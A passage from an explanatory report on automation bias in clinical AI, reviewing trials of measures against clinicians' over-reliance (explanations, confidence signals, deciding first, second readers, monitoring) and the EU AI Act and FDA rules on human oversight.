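A hospital that watched only its overall detection rate would have the same problem, because the rate could rise for years while endoscopists' unaided performance fell. In Reason's terms, that decline would be a latent condition, because the endoscopist's own search is a defence against growths the software misses, and it could weaken without visible effect as long as the software kept working well. The fall in Poland came to light only because the trial included days without the AI.

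Clinicians' own impressions are a poor substitute for such a test. GI & Hepatology News reported that in a survey of 124 endoscopists from the veterans' study, a quarter worried about over-reliance and half thought the software raised too many false alarms. These answers do not show whether the worried endoscopists had actually become dependent on the software.

A system outage would suddenly expose any dependence. The Polish "off" days were a little like planned outages of a single tool, but the endoscopists could see that the AI was off, and everything else worked. If a hospital's whole ordering system fails, doctors may lose drug alerts and patients' medication records at once, so poor performance would not by itself prove that they had lost skill. They would at least know that they had to check for themselves, whereas doctors at Brigham and Women's Hospital had no such warning when the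 thyroid reminders gradually disappeared.

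## Trials of measures against over-reliance

The table sorts measures against over-reliance by the kind of failure they are meant to stop. Most try to change what a clinician does at the moment of decision, so they target active failures. Others change the software's role or the way a hospital supervises it, which removes a latent condition or adds a defence. *Exploring the risks of automation bias in healthcare artificial intelligence applications*, by Abdelwanis, Alarafati and colleagues, instead separates prevention during design from mitigation after a hospital has installed the tool. The table does not use that division because a feature such as an explanation is part of the design but works only if a busy clinician uses it.

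| Measure | How it should work | Aimed at |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Clinicians learn that the tool can be wrong and how to check it | Active failures |
| Accountability | People who expect to justify a decision look for more evidence | Active failures |
| Explanations | Clinicians see the tool's reasons and reject bad ones | Active failures |
| Confidence signals | Clinicians check uncertain advice more closely | Active failures |
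| Deciding first | Clinicians form an opinion before the tool can influence it | Active failures |
| AI as a second reader | Two separate opinions reveal disagreements for somebody to settle | Latent conditions |
| Monitoring | The hospital looks for faults across many patients | Latent conditions |
| Responsibility for thresholds and rules | A named person reviews each setting and records each change | Latent conditions |

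### Training and accountability

Skitka's experiment with students who worked alone or in pairs on simulated flights also tested training. Students who had learned about automation bias beforehand followed fewer of the aid's wrong messages, but they missed just as many of the events it failed to announce. When an aid is silent, a trained person has no message to question. Instead of teaching people about the bias, Manzey's group let some of them see an aid fail a few times during practice, and those people later checked more of its recommendations before following them.

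Training appears to help only briefly, probably because people check a reliable tool less over time. Physicians in Qazi's trial still followed planted errors even after a 20-hour course on AI.

Holding people accountable gives them a reason to keep checking the automation. In another of Skitka's experiments, students who expected to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors of both omission and commission. In Mosier's experiment with airline pilots, telling pilots that they were accountable made no clear difference. Pilots who already felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful to begin with.

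Doctors are already accountable for their patients, so reminding them of it may add little. A stricter warning about responsibility would probably not have helped the overloaded resident in San Francisco. Accountability can also push clinicians towards disuse. If a hospital disciplines clinicians for following wrong advice but never for ignoring good advice, they can protect themselves by ignoring the tool, even though this does not make patients safer.

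### Explanations

An explanation might let a clinician see that the software reached its answer for a bad reason. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes the best-known test of this idea, which took place in 2022 and 2023. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues gave 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, including their chest X-rays. The clinicians judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was to be the cause.

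Each clinician saw two cases without AI, three with predictions from an ordinary model and three with predictions from a deliberately biased one. Half of the clinicians also saw explanations, images that highlighted the parts of the X-ray the model had used. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time.

| Change in accuracy, in percentage points | Without explanations | With explanations |
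|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The explanations reduced the harm from the biased model by about 2 points, which could easily be due to chance (margin of error −2.7 to 7.2). Yet some of these images plainly showed that the model was using irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Jabbour commented that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it is meant to communicate. A highlighted patch shows which part of the image the model used, but the clinician still has to work out why that part should matter.

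Jabbour's trial is several years old, and chatbots now give explanations in ordinary language, but these do not seem to prevent over-reliance either. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested such explanations and found that they raised the share of correct advice that participants followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. Participants rejected 40.0% of wrong advice without an explanation and 37.7% with one, a difference that could be due to chance.

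Research with clinicians has mostly had similar results. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw an AI's prediction, but only to 88.5% when they also saw an explanation. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) concludes that almost all types of explanation change how much weight clinicians give to AI advice without necessarily helping them tell good advice from bad. It also cites experiments by Xu and colleagues on skin conditions, in which explanations increased automation bias among laypeople, while experienced physicians resisted wrong advice better.

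An explanation is probably most useful when it makes the advice quicker to check. If a drug alert names the two drugs that interact and links to the relevant page of a reference book, a doctor can verify it in seconds. A fluent paragraph about why a patient has pneumonia comes from the same program as the diagnosis, so, like the barcode scan in San Francisco, it is not an independent check.

### Confidence signals

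Software can also show how likely its advice is to be correct, so that clinicians know which advice to check. An experiment with veterinary radiologists suggests that they may pay less attention to the confidence score than to the mark beside it.

Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, asked 19 veterinary radiologists to look for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. An AI gave each finding a confidence score and put a red triangle beside those that scored 60% or more. When radiologists saw this information from the start, they reported 20% of the findings that scored just under 60% and 48% of those that scored just over it, although the scores of the two groups were almost the same.

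The triangle does not explain all of that jump. Other radiologists, who looked at the X-rays before they saw the AI's output and seldom changed their minds afterwards, reported 25% of the findings just under the line and 40% of those just over it. Comparing the two groups suggests that the triangle added about 13 percentage points. It mostly affected findings that were not critical to the animal's health, so the radiologists may have checked the critical ones more carefully.

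A more drastic way for software to signal low confidence is to give no advice. The selective prediction study mentioned earlier tested this with clinicians. Withholding wrong predictions restored most of the accuracy that clinicians had lost by seeing them, but the clinicians then missed more diagnoses than they did without the software. They may have taken the lack of a prediction as mild reassurance.

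Any confidence signal is also useful only if the software's confidence is lower when it is wrong, which was not the case for the chatbots that under-rated psychiatric emergencies.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

A clinician who has already reached a diagnosis can compare it with the software's. Fogliato and colleagues tested this by making some radiologists record a provisional answer before they saw the AI's. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, also compared answering first with seeing the AI's answer first, using 70 American physicians and a customised version of GPT-4. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, made the same comparison with 48 physicians and final-year medical students in Germany, who judged whether recorded heart sounds were normal.

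| Experiment | Score when AI came first | Score when the clinician decided first |
|---|---|---|
| Fogliato, AI right | 96% | 94% |
| Fogliato, AI wrong | 62% | 66% |
| Everett, no planted errors | 85% | 82% |
| Schlicker, AI always wrong | 65% | 52% |

(Fogliato's figures are for the findings on which radiologists were least likely to disagree.)

Deciding first made the veterinary radiologists less likely to agree with the AI whether it was right or wrong, so it reduced misuse and increased disuse. They revised only 70 of their 10,560 provisional answers, or 5% of those that conflicted with the AI. The dermatologists in Küper's study, who also answered first, were nearly as reluctant to accept good advice. Deciding first brought the radiologists no overall gain because the AI was more accurate than they were. Whether it would help elsewhere depends on how often the software is wrong and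 how much each kind of error harms the patient.

In Schlicker's experiment, deciding before seeing the AI's answer did not help. The AI was correct on 90% of the heart sounds in the first block of ten, 60% in the second, 50% in the third and none in the last. Participants who had already given their own answer often switched to the AI's wrong one. The gap of about 12 points in the last block could be due to chance, but it does not suggest a benefit.

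Confidence may explain the difference between the experiments. The radiologists were doing their everyday job, while many of Schlicker's participants were still in training and had rated their skill at listening to hearts as only average. Schlicker and colleagues had told them that the AI was 96% accurate. As the AI got worse, the participants became less confident in their own first answers, although those answers were as accurate as before. They seem to have blamed themselves for their disagreements with the AI.

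Having clinicians assess a case before they see the AI's answer adds at most a modest amount of time. Fogliato's radiologists spent about 190 seconds on each X-ray in either order. In Everett's trial, physicians took 631 seconds per case when the AI went first and 688 when they did, a difference that could be due to chance. Without the six participants who had not followed the instructions, the difference was 92 seconds and statistically significant. An extra minute and a half per case matters a great deal in a crowded emergency department, though it matters little when the diagnosis is puzzling.

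Everett's trial tested whether good AI advice helps physicians when they see it before or after giving their own answer, but not whether either order protects against bad advice. Physicians in both groups scored higher than those using only conventional resources, who averaged 75%. On the final diagnosis and next steps, those who saw the AI's advice first did better by about 9 points. When physicians answered first, their answer seemed to influence the AI, even though it had been instructed to analyse the case independently.

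Hospitals may have other reasons to let the doctor decide first. Participants in *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust* (2026) said unprompted that they preferred this order, and deciding first keeps clinicians practising a skill they will need when the software fails.

### AI as a second reader

If the software reads a scan separately and a third person settles any disagreement, the clinician never sees the software's advice and so cannot defer to it, although both may still miss the same difficult cases. In the invented example with 1,000 patients, the clinician using the tool missed 68 of them. If she and the tool had worked separately and had both missed the same 40, an ideal arbitrator could have reduced the misses to 40. This arrangement would also take up the arbitrator's time, much of it on false alarms.

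MASAI, a Swedish breast screening trial, is the strongest test so far of giving AI a formal role in reading mammograms, though its AI was not a blind second reader. According to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, two radiologists normally read every mammogram in Sweden. In the AI group, software marked suspicious areas for the radiologists and gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one or two of them would read it.

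The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next round. They include cancers the readers missed and others that grew quickly after screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the final results for nearly 106,000 women.

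| | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The interval cancer rate was 12% lower with AI, with a margin of error from 35% lower to 18% higher. The researchers had decided beforehand to accept AI-supported screening if they could rule out a rate more than 20% higher, and the upper limit of 18% was just below that threshold. The trial therefore shows that AI-supported screening is not much worse on this measure, but not that it prevents interval cancers. AI support also cut the radiologists' reading work by 44%, a large saving where radiologists are scarce.

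The rise in sensitivity needs careful interpretation. The published percentages imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without it, a difference of 76, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers with AI. Some of the extra cancers would probably have been found at the next screening, and a few might never have caused illness. Finding a cancer earlier can still help the patient, but it would take longer follow-up to learn how often it did.

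The trial is somewhat reassuring about over-reliance. Radiologists saw the software's marks and could have trusted them too much, but any errors this caused did not noticeably outweigh the benefits. The overall rate cannot show whether errors shifted from some cases to others. If the AI mistakenly gives a woman's cancer a low score, she loses both the software's mark and the second radiologist.

### Monitoring and responsibility

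A hospital that has installed a tool can track how often it raises alerts, how often clinicians disagree with it and how often it is wrong. A simple graph of alerts over time revealed the missing lead-test reminders at Brigham and Women's Hospital. Schlicker and colleagues argue that hospitals and developers are better placed than physicians to detect such faults, because they can see shifts across many patients and are not treating anyone at the time. In their experiment, only 6 of the 48 participants mentioned afterwards that the AI had got worse, though when asked directly, 18 said they had noticed.

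*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) followed a tool for detecting pulmonary embolisms and found that radiologists' disagreement with it fell sharply over the first two years and then levelled off. Cases in which radiologists found an embolism that the tool had missed stayed at 2% to 3% throughout, so the fall must have come from embolisms that only the tool reported. The radiologists may have learned that the tool could detect small clots they had been missing, or they may equally have stopped questioning it. Disagreement would fall in either case, so a hospital would need experts to re-read a sample of scans without the tool to find out which was happening.

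Monitoring helps only if someone has to act on what it reveals. *From Algorithm to Bedside* (2026) lists questions that clinicians should ask before trusting a tool, including which decision it changes and who is accountable when it fails. It recommends settling who is accountable before the hospital starts using the tool. Someone should also be accountable for each threshold and rule, and should have to justify it, record any change and review it when the patients or the equipment change. The developers of the veterinary AI, for example, set its threshold at 60% to improve the accuracy of its labels, but in the experiment that setting also influenced what radiologists reported.

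The evidence for assigning clear responsibility comes from case investigations, not trials. For example, a named owner might well have noticed the unrecorded changes to the lead-test rule. Naming an owner costs little and it is obvious how it would help, but nobody knows how much harm it would prevent.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Lawmakers have mostly relied on clinicians to oversee these systems. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to "remain aware" of the tendency to over-rely on the system, which the article calls automation bias. The article does not specify how many of a system's errors overseers should catch.

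These duties do not yet apply to medical devices. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, an amending law came into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed most of the duties for high-risk systems. For AI in medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028, according to the law firm COBALT. The previous date was 2 August 2027, according to a table by FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation. Systems for triaging emergency patients are also on the Act's separate list of high-risk uses, for which the date is 2 December 2027.

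Article 14 of the AI Act may never apply directly to most medical software. Simmons & Simmons' *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation* explains that the European Commission's proposed revision of the EU's medical device rules would exempt devices from the Act's high-risk requirements unless the Commission adopted a further legal act to apply particular ones. Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reported in late November that the European Parliament would vote on the revision in December.

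Supporters of the change want to spare manufacturers two overlapping sets of rules. Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) objects that copying the safeguards into the device rules would make them depend on future decisions, while hospitals are already using the software. The concern about a gap is reasonable, but postponing the AI Act has already created one. In the meantime, existing device law still requires manufacturers to show that a product is safe and performs as intended.

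### The FDA's guidance

In the United States, whether software counts as a medical device depends partly on human review. A 2016 law exempts decision-support software that meets four criteria. The software must not analyse medical images or signals such as heart tracings. It must work with medical information about the patient or from sources such as guidelines, and it must support a health professional's decision. The professional must also be able to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so as not to rely primarily on the software.

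The current version of FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which interprets these criteria, dates from 29 January 2026. It replaced one issued on 6 January, which, according to Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), had replaced a 2022 version. The guidance is not legally binding. Gonzalez and Newberger point out in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026) that the agency issued the revision without asking for public comment, and that its commissioner presented it as a way to cut unnecessary regulation.

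The new text is more permissive in some respects. The FDA now says it will not enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. JD Supra's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* reports that the agency also removed automation bias and time pressure from the test of whether software merely supports a decision. However, both factors are still in the guidance, under the criterion on independent review. The FDA considers that clinicians making urgent decisions are unlikely to have time to check the software's reasoning, so software for such decisions remains a device. This presumably includes sepsis alarms. Scan prioritisation software is a device anyway because it analyses images.

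The distinction between urgent and other decisions is sensible, but exempting software because doctors can review its recommendations assumes that they will. The FDA's examples of exempt software include alerts about drug interactions and allergies. The medical students in Lyell's study could check every alert in a built-in drug reference, but wrong alerts still misled many of them.

The guidance also recommends that developers describe how they built and tested the software, including the patients whose data they used. This information could help the hospital staff who decide whether to buy the software, but doctors with many alerts to answer are much less likely to read it.

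### How far human review protects patients

Clinicians have information that the software lacks. They can see that a patient looks ill, hear from a relative that she is confused, or notice that a result belongs to another patient. They can also respond to faults that the designers did not foresee. When Schlicker's AI was wrong about every heart sound, its users still got 58% of them right. Without human review, none would have been right. Without a clinician, there would also be nobody at the bedside with the authority to refuse a dangerous instruction.

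*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial with real patients, looked for signs that doctors were copying a chatbot's assessments. An analysis of clinical notes could barely distinguish doctors who had the chatbot's help from those who did not. This is encouraging evidence against wholesale copying, but it does not show what the doctors would have done if the chatbot had made a serious error.

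Schlicker and colleagues propose two standards for judging whether oversight works. The clinician and the AI together should do better than the AI alone, or at least no worse than the clinician alone. Their participants failed the first standard when the AI was right 90% of the time, because they scored only 81%. They failed the second when the AI was bad, because they did worse with its advice than participants had done before seeing it. The test was narrow, since it used forty heart sounds in a quiet room and some of the participants were students. But hospital staff would also have had interruptions, other patients and less reason to expect a fault.

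Human review therefore catches some errors but misses many, and the software can make reviewers miss more. In Schlicker's experiment, participants rejected many wrong answers one at a time, but most did not realise that the system was failing. Hospitals can make review more effective by recording when and why clinicians override a tool, and by having someone look for patterns.
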